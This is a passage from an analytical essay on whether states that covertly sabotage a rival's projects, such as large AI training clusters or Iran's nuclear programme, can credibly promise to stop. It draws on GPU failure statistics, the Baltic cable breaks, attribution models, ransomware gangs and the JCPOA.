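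The rate was not stable either. Faulty computation by GPUs had once been the most common cause of interruptions at Meta but had fallen to fourth place, at 7.4 per cent. Memory faults were now the most common cause, at 23 per cent, and faults in devices attached to the servers had risen from almost nothing to 18 per cent. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that silent data corruption caused six of the interruptions to Llama 3, or 1.4 per cent of the total. In the later job, the 37 numerical interruptions made up 5.5 per cent. The two categories may not match exactly, but the share seems to have risen about fourfold. The engineers found faulty machines, not saboteurs. A government that had just made a deal with a saboteur could easily have mistaken the same rise for evidence that the saboteur had broken its promise.

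A target may not know its background fault rate, especially if the sabotage began when the project did. Even if it has a clean period to compare with, the number of faults in that period was also partly due to chance. If the clean period is as long as the one under suspicion, the time needed to detect one extra fault a day doubles from 31 to 62 days. Figures from a smaller cluster may not help much either. If each of Meta's servers held eight GPUs, the rate on 32,000 GPUs was about nine interruptions a day. Scaling that proportionally gives 29 a day on 100,000 GPUs, not 80.

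Engineers can learn more by examining faults than by counting them. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test their diagnostic tool, which picked out the right server 97.8 per cent of the time. They found a cause for all but seven of the 678 real interruptions. But the causes are mostly labels such as "memory" or "network cable", which identify the part that failed but do not rule out tampering. Some faults also give no explicit error signal. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, detected 5,948 of these in three months, alongside 38,236 failures that did give one.

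### Access that outlasts the sabotage

Even if the target is satisfied that nobody is damaging its project, the saboteur may still have access, meaning a lasting way into the target's systems or staff. Vićić and colleagues note that intruders in a computer network may be there only to watch, without doing any harm. But access used for spying can often be used for sabotage too, and the target cannot tell from the intrusion what the intruder will do next.

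A coercer has a fairly good reason to keep its access. It wants to know whether the target has really given up the project, since a target that has hidden one programme might hide another. Spying reassures the coercer but alarms the target, because an agent checking for compliance looks much like an agent waiting for orders to resume the sabotage.

More quiet months cannot show whether the sabotage has ended for good or only paused, because the target sees the same quiet either way. In the earlier example, suppose the target thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the sabotage is continuing, a 25 per cent chance that it has ended for good and a 25 per cent chance that the coercer has only paused it. After eleven quiet months, the chance that it is continuing has fallen to about 10 per cent, and the other two have risen to about 45 per cent each. However long the quiet lasts, the target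 can never be more than 50 per cent sure that the sabotage has ended for good.

If a coercer that had only paused were likely to resume soon, each month without sabotage would be evidence that it had stopped rather than paused. But a coercer might be holding its access in reserve for a crisis or a change of government, and in that case several years of restraint are weak evidence of what it will do when that time comes. Even the coercer may not know what it will choose.

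Searching for the coercer's access doesn't resolve the doubt either. Finding an intruder shows the target that the coercer could resume the sabotage, but not that it intends to. If the search finds nothing, the access may be gone or well hidden. The coercer could address the doubt directly by removing its access, but it would then lose its view of the project.

### Other suspects

A target that detects sabotage after a deal may still blame the wrong state. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender with several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to strike. The defender sees an imperfect signal, such as the location of a server or the style of malicious code, then decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It may miss a real attack, perceive one that never happened or blame the wrong attacker.

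In the model, attackers can hide behind one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more, and the others less, after every apparent attack. The others are then less likely to face retaliation, so they attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues cite the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence carried it out through North Korean internet addresses, and North Korea was an easy suspect because it had a record of such attacks.

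A state known for sabotaging a particular target also gives other saboteurs cover, because the target is likely to blame it for their attacks. If that state stops and the target knows it has stopped, the others lose their cover. But the model assumes that the target already has a correct idea of how often each attacker is likely to attack. The target doesn't know this about a coercer that has promised to stop sabotage it never admitted. If the target still thinks the coercer is active, it will blame the coercer for other states' attacks, and those states can continue at little risk.

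Tension between governments makes such mistakes more likely. In 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the Defense Department found intruders in its computer networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before learning that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

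Baliga and colleagues show that better detection can lead to more attacks. In one of their examples, Iran faces possible attacks by Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure of the culprit. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but when an attack looks Israeli, it can be 76 per cent sure, so it retaliates. Iran then learns to detect the attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. It can no longer be sure enough who is behind an apparently Saudi attack, so it stops retaliating for those, and Saudi Arabia attacks more often. Because some of these additional Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran's confidence in blaming Israel falls to 67 per cent. Iran then retaliates against nobody, and both rivals attack whenever they can.

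Knowing a saboteur's habits can mislead in a similar way. In another example, American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korean attackers use. The code appears in some North Korean attacks, so when it is missing, the analysts are more inclined to think there was no attack. Before the discovery, a suspicious signal without the code was three times as likely under a real attack as under a false alarm. Now it is only twice as likely. A target that looks for signs of past sabotage could likewise conclude that the sabotage has ended when the saboteur has only changed its methods.

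Fewer false alarms, however, always strengthen deterrence in the model. They would also help an honest coercer. If better maintenance cut the monthly chance of an accident in the earlier example from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the target would still need about eleven quiet months to become 90 per cent sure that sabotage had stopped. But the chance of an accident during those months would fall from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. An accident that did happen would look even more like sabotage, because the target would have fewer innocent explanations for it.

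### The Baltic cables

Troitskiy counts the recent breaks in cables under the Baltic Sea as tacit coercion by Russia. For such pressure to work, Western governments must realise that the breaks are deliberate. If they gave way, they would also need to be able to tell that the pressure had stopped.

Ships often break cables by accident. Between 150 and 200 cable faults occur worldwide each year, and the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, attributes 50 to 80 per cent of them to human error, according to Diario Popular's *Cables submarinos de internet*. These figures do not give a background rate for the Baltic, so governments there have had to judge each break mainly on its own evidence.

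The evidence from the winter of 2024–25 mostly suggests that the Baltic cable breaks were accidents. On 26 January 2025 a cable between Sweden and Latvia broke, and Swedish authorities seized a ship and opened an investigation into gross sabotage. Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025) attributes the break to bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship. Investigators had questioned the crew, analysed the ship's black box and obtained video of an anchor that had dropped from its bracket. Kyiv Independent's *Officials believe Baltic Sea cable damage caused by accidents, not Russian sabotage* cites a *Washington Post* report from that January that American and European intelligence services increasingly believed the various breaks were accidents.

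Other cases remained open. In November 2024 a Chinese ship, the *Yi Peng 3*, cut two cables with its anchor. Swedish accident investigators could not determine whether this was deliberate, according to Digital Watch's *Sweden unable to determine cause of Baltic Sea cable damage*. On 25 December a tanker linked to Russia, the *Eagle S*, dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres and damaged a power cable and four data cables. A Finnish court dismissed the charges against three of its officers because the damage had happened in international waters, according to WorldPorts' *Finland rejects case of cable sabotage against Eagle S-crew*. That ruling on jurisdiction did not settle whether the damage was deliberate or whether Russia had ordered it.

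Security specialists disagree about whether the breaks were accidental. Andres Vosman, a former deputy head of Estonian foreign intelligence, argues in ERR News' *Former Estonian intelligence official* that they were a coincidence, since Russia's exports depend on a calm Baltic. But he adds that Russia is too disorderly to rule out that one part of the state acted without another knowing. In ERR News' *Experts*, Erkki Koort of the Estonian Academy of Security Sciences objects that the *Washington Post* report showed only a lack of evidence that Moscow had given orders. He also doubts that NATO would have sent ships to the Baltic over an accident. His first point is fair. The second shows only that governments were worried, and a patrol might well have seemed prudent while they were still unsure.

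Troitskiy's account is difficult to test against official statements. He says that Western policymakers may play down incidents in public while privately recognising a pattern, so an official might call a break an accident whether or not it was one. But Lithuanian leaders were quick to describe the breaks as hybrid warfare, meaning hostile acts short of open war, and the country's intelligence service later said they had been accidents, according to LRT's *Lithuanian intelligence says Baltic Sea infrastructure incidents were not sabotage*. Sweden also had physical evidence, which is harder to explain away as diplomatic tact. If Russia did mean the breaks as a message, many of its intended recipients attributed them to bad seamanship instead.

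NATO began a patrol mission called Baltic Sentry in January 2025. Ukrinform's *Moscow currently has no plans to attack Baltic states* reports that in December Estonia's intelligence chief said there had been no further cable incidents since the mission started. The patrols might have deterred Russian sabotage, or Russia might have stopped for its own reasons. There might also have been no sabotage campaign, and crews had become more careful or luckier. As in the worked example, the lack of incidents could not show which explanation was right.

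The quiet spell ended on New Year's Eve, when Finland detained the *Fitburg*, a cargo ship that had sailed from St Petersburg, after a cable in the Gulf of Finland was damaged. Two weeks later, QOSHE's column *Baltic Cable-Cutting Is Back* (2026) counted six damaged cables in less than a week after a "yearlong hiatus". Its headline treats the new breaks as the return of an old campaign. A suspicious target would read them the same way, although accidents involving one careless ship, or a few ships in bad weather, could also end a quiet year.

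The *Fitburg* case produced stronger evidence of wrongdoing than the earlier ones. In November 2026 a Helsinki court sentenced the ship's Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and an Azerbaijani crew member to two years and ten months, for aggravated damage to two cables. LB.ua's report on the verdict, *Фінський суд увязнив російського капітана за пошкодження підводних кабелів у Балтійському морі* (2026), mentions no finding that the Russian state had directed them. Finland held the ship and its crew, which is far more than most targets of sabotage can expect. Even so, the Baltic governments cannot learn from the verdict whether a promise from Moscow would have kept the cables safe.

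## What holds a coercer to a promise made in secret

A target that cannot see whether sabotage has stopped may still trust a promise to stop if it knows the coercer would lose something by continuing. The coercer might lose money, the target's concession, or its leader's standing at home. Most of these losses depend on somebody finding out, so secrecy makes them weaker deterrents, but it weakens some much more than others.

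### Self-interest

When sabotage takes few resources and is easy to deny, the burden of carrying it out does little to restrain a coercer whose demands have been met. Pauly adds that a coercer may even gain by attacking a target that has already conceded, because it often wants its rival weaker anyway.

The risk of discovery may supply some of the missing restraint. Let g be what the coercer gains by continuing after a deal, k the cost of the operation, and L what it loses if the target concludes that it has broken its word. Everyone notices an air raid, so breaking a promise not to bomb pays only if g is greater than k + L. A target may overlook sabotage, however, and it may also blame the coercer for an accident. Let a be the chance that the target blames the coercer if the sabotage continues, and b the chance that it does so if the sabotage has stopped. Continuing then pays if

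g > k + (a − b)L.

The earlier example of quiet months gives a rough size for a − b. Over eleven months, accidents alone had a 20 per cent chance of causing at least one serious failure. Sabotage at the old pace raised that to 91 per cent, and sabotage at a much slower pace raised it to 43 per cent. Suppose the target treats any failure as a breach, and L is 20. Continuing at the old pace then adds about 14 to the coercer's expected loss, while the slower pace adds less than 5. The fear of discovery therefore deters heavy sabotage much more than light sabotage.

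Suspicion also helps only up to a point. A target that blames the coercer for every breakdown, whatever the evidence, makes a and b equal. The coercer then loses nothing by continuing the sabotage, because it would be blamed anyway.

The size of L depends largely on how the target can respond to a breach. The most obvious response is to restart the project, but the target can do that only if it has kept the people and equipment. The coercer would like a concession that the target cannot reverse, but such a concession leaves the target with less leverage afterwards. The target might instead retaliate or complain to other governments. It can restart the project or retaliate on suspicion alone, whereas other governments will probably want evidence.

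A coercer has least reason to continue sabotage when compliance removes its purpose. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book, Pauly borrows a distinction from the political scientist Kenneth Oye between extortion and explanation. An extortionist creates a link between two actions ("do this or I will do that"), while someone who explains points out a link that already exists ("if you do this, I will have no need to do that"). Pauly's example is from 2016, when Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, threatened to put Syrian refugees on buses to Greece and Bulgaria, and the European Union agreed to pay billions of euros towards the refugee crisis. The money helped to house and feed the refugees in Turkey, which made the threat less likely to come true.

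If fear of a project is a state's only reason for sabotaging it, the state has no reason to continue once the project is gone. But the target has to believe that fear was the real motive. If the two states compete in many fields, the target may suspect that the coercer would gladly slow down whatever the target builds next.

Inertia may help a little. Pauly points out that sanctions are already in force when negotiations take place, so the coercer must act to lift them, and a legislature or ministry can easily fail to do so. Sabotage, by contrast, usually takes continued effort, so a government that loses interest in a campaign, or wants its specialists for something else, may keep its promise by doing nothing. But inertia adds no penalty for breaking the promise, and a target cannot count on its rival losing interest.

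### Audience costs

Leaders may also keep their word because people at home would punish them for publicly breaking it. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost and have mostly used the idea to explain threats. A president who publicly threatens to fight will look weak if he backs down, so foreign governments should take the threat more seriously. The same reasoning could apply to a public promise not to attack.

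In the model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017), threats are useful in many crises because there is typically a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat can win a state a better one. Assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them, either because the two sides put too little value on outcomes between victory and defeat or because power is shifting between them. A target that gives up a weapons programme or a leading research project may well be in that last situation, since the concession itself can shift power towards the coercer.

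According to Cebul and colleagues, Kydd and McManus make assurances work by assuming that domestic audiences punish leaders who break public ones. A coercer that denies its sabotage cannot easily rely on this, because voters cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise they never heard. He might instead make a vaguer public pledge, such as one not to interfere with another country's civilian research, without admitting that his government ever has. But voters could punish him only if they learned that he had broken it, and he could deny any later sabotage as he denied the rest.

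Even voters who found out about the broken promise might not object. Pauly suggests that part of the audience may want the coercer to punish the target whatever it does. A leader caught sabotaging a hated rival after a deal could gain more support from these voters than he loses among those who care about keeping promises.

Scholars also disagree about how much audience costs matter even when threats and promises are public. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found hardly any evidence of them in crises since 1945. That study concerned threats, and the evidence for promises is somewhat stronger. Cebul and colleagues cite Levy and others (2015), who found evidence that leaders lose public support when they enter a conflict after publicly promising restraint. But voters who object to being drawn into a war may not object in the same way to sabotage, which requires nothing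 of them. If audience costs are generally weak, a coercer loses little by making its promise in secret, mainly because a public promise would not be much more credible.

A state might also reassure a rival without making any promise. *Costly Concealment* (2022) presents a formal model in which states do this by keeping up a cooperative public face. The model rests on the assumption that hiding hostile plans behind a friendly face is a burden, so friendliness is some evidence of friendly intentions. Other researchers had tended to dismiss friendly words as cheap talk, which proves nothing because a hostile state can easily engage in it too. The model's reasoning is less reassuring to a target that has already suffered years of denied sabotage, because it knows that this coercer can bear the burden of deception.

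### A secret that the target could reveal

Secrecy can make a promise more believable. A leader who wants to reassure an enemy may face opponents at home who would punish him for talking to it. If he offers assurances in private, the enemy can harm him by publishing them. *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) argues that this is why private assurances can be credible even when the leader gives up nothing to make them. The leader shows that he is serious by giving the enemy this power over him. He also accepts a danger he cannot control, which Yarhi-Milo calls "autonomous risk". Her cases are Richard Nixon's secret assurances to China's leaders in 1972 and the secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the first Oslo accord in 1993.

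When a government privately offers to end its sabotage, the target could publish the offer. The more clearly the offer admits responsibility, the more publication would damage the government, and so the more the offer should convince the target. A hint that the target's equipment might soon become more reliable would embarrass nobody if it came out, so it proves very little. On this account, a coercer can be believed without admitting anything publicly, but it has to give up some deniability towards the target.

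However, publishing the promise would punish the leader for making it, whether or not he kept it. A leader who had secretly continued the sabotage might even have a better defence at home than one who had stopped. If his opponents accused him of going soft on an enemy, he could tell them that the sabotage had continued. The target would then have used up its means of punishing him and learned that his word was worthless.

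The target may not want to publish the deal anyway. Doing so would reveal that it had given in to sabotage, and a secret deal appealed to it partly because it could hide this. It would be more willing to publish after a blatant breach than after a few suspicious breakdowns.

The pressure also falls on the leader who made the promise rather than on the state. A new government might be pleased to see its predecessor embarrassed, and would feel no obligation to keep a bargain it had opposed. The argument is weaker for a leader who faces no serious opposition at home, because the enemy would have no strong rivals to whom it could reveal the bargain. It applies best to a weak government making a promise that many of its supporters would hate.

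Governments sometimes keep promises they make in secret. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the president's brother Robert Kennedy offered the Soviet ambassador a trade and insisted that it stay secret. The Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba, and the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The United States withdrew the Jupiters six months later, and according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Kennedy administration officials refused to admit the trade for 25 years.

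This fits Yarhi-Milo's argument fairly well, since the Soviet government could have embarrassed Kennedy by announcing the deal. But it could also check whether the missiles had left Turkey, which is much easier than checking whether saboteurs have stopped. Pauly also doubts that the trade was decisive. He regards the missiles in Turkey as an inducement and the American pledge not to invade Cuba as the coercive assurance, and he cites research in Russian archives suggesting that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was preparing to settle for the pledge alone.

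### Watchdogs and whistleblowers

A coercer's own citizens may be better placed than the target to discover a broken promise. In *Credible Commitment in Covert Affairs*, Spaniel and Poznansky (2018) ask when a leader can credibly promise not to carry out covert operations, since outsiders cannot see whether he is doing so. Their model explains why a government might want to make secret misconduct more dangerous for itself, though they did not write about promises to foreign targets.

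The model has an executive, a watchdog and a whistleblower. The executive, such as a president, decides whether to carry out a controversial operation. The watchdog, such as Congress, chooses how hard to investigate without seeing this decision. The whistleblower may expose the operation even if the watchdog does nothing. If the operation comes out, the executive suffers what Spaniel and Poznansky call a revelation cost. An investigation also uses up the executive's time and political capital, even if there was nothing to find.

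In a simplified version with invented numbers, an operation is worth 10 to the executive. If nobody investigates, a whistleblower has a 20 per cent chance of exposing it. An investigation raises the chance of exposure to 60 per cent and lowers the executive's payoff by 3, whether or not the executive is guilty.

If the revelation cost is only 10, the executive expects to lose at most 6 through exposure. It goes ahead even when it expects an investigation, because it still comes out 1 ahead after its losses from the investigation. A promise to refrain would not be credible, and the executive does not want to make one.

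If the coercer would lose 55 by being exposed, whistleblowers alone are enough to deter the operation, because a 20 per cent chance of exposure means an expected loss of 11, which outweighs the gain of 10. The watchdog can work this out, so the promise is credible even if the watchdog does not investigate.

At a revelation cost of 30, neither side can stick to one choice. If the watchdog never investigated, the executive would act, since it would expect to lose only 6 from exposure. If the watchdog always investigated, the executive would expect to lose 18 and would refrain, leaving the watchdog nothing to investigate. The executive therefore acts some of the time, and the watchdog in this example investigates one time in three, which makes the overall chance of exposure one in three. The executive's expected loss from exposure then equals the value of the operation, and it loses another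 1 on average to investigations.

The executive would be better off if the revelation cost rose from 30 to 55. It would have to give up the operations, which brought it no net gain, but it would also escape the investigations. Spaniel and Poznansky therefore think an executive may choose to increase its own punishment by outlawing a whole class of operations. It can also make whistleblowing easier. In the example, raising the chance of a leak from 20 to 35 per cent would make the executive refrain even if the revelation cost stayed at 30.

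*The Logic of Credible Commitments in the Covert Sphere*, by Poznansky and Spaniel, uses Gerald Ford's reform of American intelligence as its historical case. By their account, Congress, the press and the public gave presidents a nearly free hand in covert affairs for more than 25 years after 1947. Revelation costs were low, and no president in that period wanted reform. The Watergate scandal followed, along with allegations that the intelligence agencies had plotted political assassinations and spied on people at home. In 1976 Ford issued Executive Order 11905, which banned political assassination and created an Intelligence Oversight Board to make whistleblowing easier. Poznansky and Spaniel argue that he wanted to convince Congress and others that neither he nor later presidents would repeat these abuses, but that promises alone were not enough to do so.

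The order of events supports them, since Ford acted only after the political danger had risen. But a president under that much pressure might also have accepted reforms to avoid harsher ones from Congress, whether or not he expected his reforms to make anyone trust him. It is hard to distinguish these motives using a single case.

Applying the model to a foreign target is a large further step, because the watchdog punishes the executive for offending people at home. Assassination and domestic spying did offend them, but Congress might not mind learning that the executive had sabotaged a rival's weapons programme, or might complain that the executive had not done more. The punishment for exposure would then be too light to restrain the executive, however many whistleblowers there were.

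A whistleblower also needs to know that somebody has done something wrong. If only a few officials know of the promise to the target, an engineer or intelligence officer who learns of new sabotage may not know that it breaks a deal. If more people knew of the promise, a breach would be more likely to leak, but so would the promise itself and the earlier sabotage. A legal ban on a type of operation avoids some of this problem, because staff can recognise a breach without knowing about any deal. The target would still have to believe that staff would speak up, and in many countries anyone who did would go to prison or worse.

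Oversight may also come too late. Poznansky and Spaniel point out that American leaders can often keep documents secret for decades. A target that has given up a project wants to know what will happen over the next few years, and gains little if historians eventually show that the coercer cheated.

The restraints may not last either. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress and the public again gave presidents wide freedom, and Poznansky and Spaniel mention President Bush's efforts to weaken the Intelligence Oversight Board as a possible result. A foreign government would therefore have to judge both how strong the rules are and whether they would survive a crisis, when it would most fear new sabotage.

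### Messages sent by covert action

Adversaries seem to understand and believe some covert messages. *Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo 2017) uses declassified records to study how the Soviet Union and the United States secretly armed local forces in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War. It finds that both the other side and the local allies noticed the aid and drew conclusions about how determined the sender was. If governments can read one another's intentions from secret arms shipments, a target might also be able to tell that a saboteur means to stop.

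Carson and Yarhi-Milo give three reasons why covert action can show resolve, or willingness to stand firm. The sender spends resources it cannot recover, risks escalation by the other side, and takes political risks at home. In each case, a less determined government would probably have stayed out.

O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds their case studies persuasive but thinks the same evidence can suggest weakness. Covert action generally costs less than open intervention and is often meant to avoid escalation. O'Rourke counts 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only six overt ones. In Guatemala in 1954 and Chile between 1964 and 1973, American leaders knew that an invasion was more likely to succeed but did not think the stakes justified one. A targeted government might reasonably have concluded that Washington did not care enough to do more.

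A coercer's promise to stop could be more reassuring if it does not care very much about the dispute, because it may be content to take the concession and leave. But if it chose sabotage because sabotage is easy, it can also easily continue.

Most of the reasons to believe a covert threat do not apply to a promise to stop. Spending money to gain access to a rival's project shows that the coercer takes the project seriously, but it also makes sabotage cheaper to resume than to start from nothing. To make stopping costly in the same way, the coercer would have to throw away that investment in view of the target.

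Risking escalation also shows that a coercer is determined. Ending the sabotage reduces that risk, so any coercer might pause for a while, even one that plans to start again. Fear of retaliation can be a good reason to keep a promise, but it belongs in L with the other losses from getting caught. This fear protects the target only to the extent that the target can detect a breach and retaliate.

Political risk at home applies here more readily. A leader who secretly arms foreign fighters against his opponents' wishes shows that he is more hawkish than they are. One who secretly calls off a popular campaign against an enemy shows that he will take a risk for peace, which puts him in the position Yarhi-Milo describes. The signal has the same weakness here, because the leader may be gone in a year or may have no opposition to fear.

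Restraint is also harder to interpret than action. O'Rourke asks how the audience can know that a covert intervention is a message, when governments have many other reasons for acting secretly. An arms shipment at least gives the other side something to interpret, whereas a coercer that keeps its promise can show only that more months have passed without sabotage.

### What ransomware gangs have to lose

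Criminals who use ransomware face a similar problem. They encrypt a victim's files, making them unreadable, and demand payment for the key. They hide who they are, and the victim cannot sue them for breach of contract, but the victim still has to believe that paying will help.

Pauly uses the WannaCry attack of May 2017 to show what happens when victims do not believe a coercer's promise. Hackers linked to North Korea infected 230,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded between $300 and $600 for each. They gave victims little reason to expect their files back and made little effort to restore them. After a week, only about 300 victims had paid, or just over one in a thousand, for a total of $95,000. The NotPetya attack the following month hit more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and spread to 64 other countries. Analysts concluded that its code had no working way to restore the files.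 The two attacks together brought in barely $100,000.

These figures don't show how many victims refused because they distrusted the attackers. Some presumably had copies of their files, or had nothing on the machine worth $300. Better evidence comes from Baltimore, where the mayor refused to pay a $76,000 ransom in 2019 partly because nobody could guarantee that the city would get its files back. Pauly also notes that victims are more likely to pay when the ransom is fairly low, when they need the data immediately, as a hospital does, or when insurance covers the cost. The condition for compliance, (p − q)C > B, would predict this pattern.

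Gangs that live by ransom have a reason to unlock victims' files more reliably than WannaCry's operators did. Many keep their members' identities secret but attack one victim after another under the same name, so victims and their advisers can find out whether earlier victims got working keys. A gang that cheats may lose future payments under that name. Cebul and colleagues describe the same mechanism among states. A government can back a promise with its reputation for restraint, because if it cheated one target, it would lose concessions from others later.

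A state that denies its sabotage has no such name to protect, except perhaps with a target that has dealt with it before. A gang can stay anonymous and still claim its attacks under a name, which makes its promises easier to believe than those of a well-known state that claims nothing. This advantage lasts only as long as the gang expects to keep using the name. A gang that is about to disband can cheat its last victims without losing future business.

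The name also protects a victim better against some kinds of cheating than others. The victim can test a decryption key, perhaps on a few files before it pays, and will soon know whether the rest open. Many gangs also steal a copy of the data and demand payment for deleting it. The victim cannot test that promise, because the gang can't show that no copy remains. If the data appears for sale a year later, the victim may not be able to tell whether the gang sold it or somebody else had also stolen it.

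A state's promise to stop sabotage is much more like a ransomware gang's promise to delete stolen data than like its handing over a decryption key. A state that keeps its access, like a gang that keeps a copy of the data, can break its promise long after getting what it demanded.

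## Who is able to stop the sabotage: Iran and its adversaries

Spoilers can continue sabotage after a coercer has honestly promised to stop. When nobody admits responsibility, the target may not know whose promise it needs. Iran has faced this problem for much of the past two decades. Its main adversaries, the United States and Israel, both want to stop it from building a nuclear weapon, but they have often disagreed about what terms to accept. Iran blames both for operations that neither has admitted.

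Iran learned early that a promise from the wrong state is of little use. Between 2003 and 2005 it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany over its uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The United States stayed out of the talks and insisted that Iran not enrich uranium at all. Pauly argues that Iran had no reason to expect American restraint in return for a deal with the Europeans. He admits that the case is weak evidence for his theory, because the threat of an American invasion was fading at the same time. When the United States joined a new offer in 2006, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice refused to discuss security assurances.

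### Stuxnet and the killings of scientists

Pauly writes that Stuxnet began damaging the centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009, later than Vićić and colleagues do. President Obama had spent much of that year trying to improve relations with Iran. He recorded a greeting for the Iranian new year and wrote twice to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Colin Kahl, who advised the vice president on national security, later said the aim was to persuade Iran's leaders that Washington did not want to overthrow them. Many experts believe that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet together, though neither government has admitted it. If they are right, American officials were sabotaging Iran's nuclear programme while trying to improve relations with its leaders.

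Sabotage probably does not explain why Iran rejected the offer, since its engineers did not yet know that anyone was attacking them. Iran's leaders doubted American intentions anyway, and the sanctions were still bearable. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad showed interest in trading enriched uranium for reactor fuel, but backed out when critics at home called him weak.

Murder is harder to mistake for an accident than damage to equipment is. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed several scientists connected with Iran's nuclear programme. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. The United States denied any involvement, while Israel neither confirmed nor denied its own. The American denial may well have been true, but it would have done little to reassure Iran. If Israel was acting alone, an American promise to stop would have been worthless unless the United States could control Israel. If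 the two were acting together, the promise would have come from a government that was lying about the killings.

The killings did not make Iran give up enrichment. In April 2012 the Obama administration was still demanding that Iran stop work at Fordow, an enrichment plant dug into a mountain, and send its most highly enriched uranium abroad.

### How Washington restrained an Israeli air strike

The best evidence about American control over Israel concerns an Israeli air strike on Iran that never happened. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, wanted to be able to bomb Iran's nuclear sites before Iran had protected them too well. In November 2010 an inner group of eight ministers met at a facility of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to consider a plan. The head of the armed forces, Gaby Ashkenazi, would not approve it because he thought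 Israel still lacked the means. Debate over a strike peaked in late 2011 and early 2012. In February 2012 Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, thought Israel was very likely to strike in April, May or June, but by the middle of the year the plan had lapsed.

Pauly describes how Washington helped bring this about. It refused to give Israel the refuelling aircraft and heavy bombs needed for a strike, and shared its own strike plans to show that Israel could leave the job to the United States. Kahl called the policy "big hugs, little punches". American intelligence watched Israeli air bases, especially on moonless nights. Senior officials also visited Israel often, at one point every week, because an attack during a visit would have embarrassed both governments. Gary Samore, then the White House coordinator for arms control, said this was deliberate. The administration later publicized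 its consultations with Israel about Iran, which Pauly thinks were partly a signal to Tehran.

In the summer of 2012, American and Iranian officials began secret talks in Oman. Pauly finds the timing suggestive because Iran began negotiating after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, when it could be more confident that Washington alone would decide whether to bomb it. If Iran had responded only to the threat, it should have been most willing to negotiate while an Israeli attack seemed imminent.

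The dates only partly fit this explanation. Pauly places the first meeting in Oman in June 2012, when Panetta still expected a strike. The next trip he mentions was in March 2013. By then the Israeli threat had clearly receded, but sanctions had also become much more painful, so the timing alone is not enough to tell which change mattered more to Iran.

Most of the evidence about Iranian beliefs also comes from American officials. Kahl says the Iranians assumed that Israel would attack only with American permission. If he is right, they never saw Israel as an independent spoiler, and Israeli restraint would have reassured them mainly about American intentions. Jake Sullivan, one of the first American negotiators in Oman, thinks this mistaken view of Israel as an American pawn helped the United States. In the case of sabotage, the same view could easily hurt the United States, because Iran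 would take any Israeli operation as proof that the Americans were negotiating in bad faith. Sullivan also recalls that Iranian negotiators wanted a promise that the United States would not attack, and he believes they wanted it to cover Israel too.

Even if the United States could prevent an Israeli air strike, it could not necessarily prevent Israeli sabotage. Israeli jets had to fly a thousand miles to their targets and refuel on the way, and the United States could watch their bases for preparations. A computer virus or an assassin needed no American aircraft and gave much less warning. The United States therefore had the least control over sabotage, which Israel was also less likely to admit than an air strike.

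### The 2013 and 2015 agreements

The secret talks led to an interim agreement in November 2013. Iran limited its enrichment and installed no new centrifuges, and in return gained access to $7 billion of its frozen money. In July 2015 it reached a full agreement, the JCPOA, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and accept intrusive inspections, while the other side lifted sanctions related to the nuclear programme.

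American politicians, like Israel, could also spoil the deal. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that a future president could cancel it with "the stroke of a pen". The White House could not get the two-thirds vote in the Senate that a treaty would need, so it negotiated a law that let Congress review the deal and vote to disapprove it. The president could veto that vote, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to block the deal. The law passed two months before the agreement. According to Pauly, American officials believed that the law reassured the Iranians, who had asked what would happen under a Republican president.

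The negotiators also tried to stop Washington from reimposing the lifted sanctions with a different justification, such as terrorism, by making that a violation of the agreement. Iran never admitted to having had a weapons programme, and American officials did not insist that it do so because they were satisfied that they knew what it had done. The two sides could therefore reach a detailed agreement while Iran denied its past conduct, but they could put its future conduct under inspection, and nobody had offered Iran anything comparable for sabotage.

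The agreement does mention sabotage, in a part about civil nuclear cooperation. Point 10.2 of *Annex III*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), says cooperation "can be envisaged" on training to help Iran protect itself against nuclear security threats, "including sabotage". The other parties, and possibly other states, were "prepared to cooperate" on this "as appropriate". The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231*, which endorsed the agreement, encouraged states to cooperate with Iran in line with the annex.

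Naftali Bennett, then Israel's education minister, overstated the deal's obligation when he complained, as The Jewish Press reported, that it required the world to help train Iran to protect its facilities against attack. Under the annex, the states involved would have to agree on each project, and not all of them need take part. The annex sets no date or budget for the training and does not say who the saboteurs might be. The clause also contains no promise by anyone to refrain from sabotage. Israel, which disliked even the offer of training, was not a party to the agreement.

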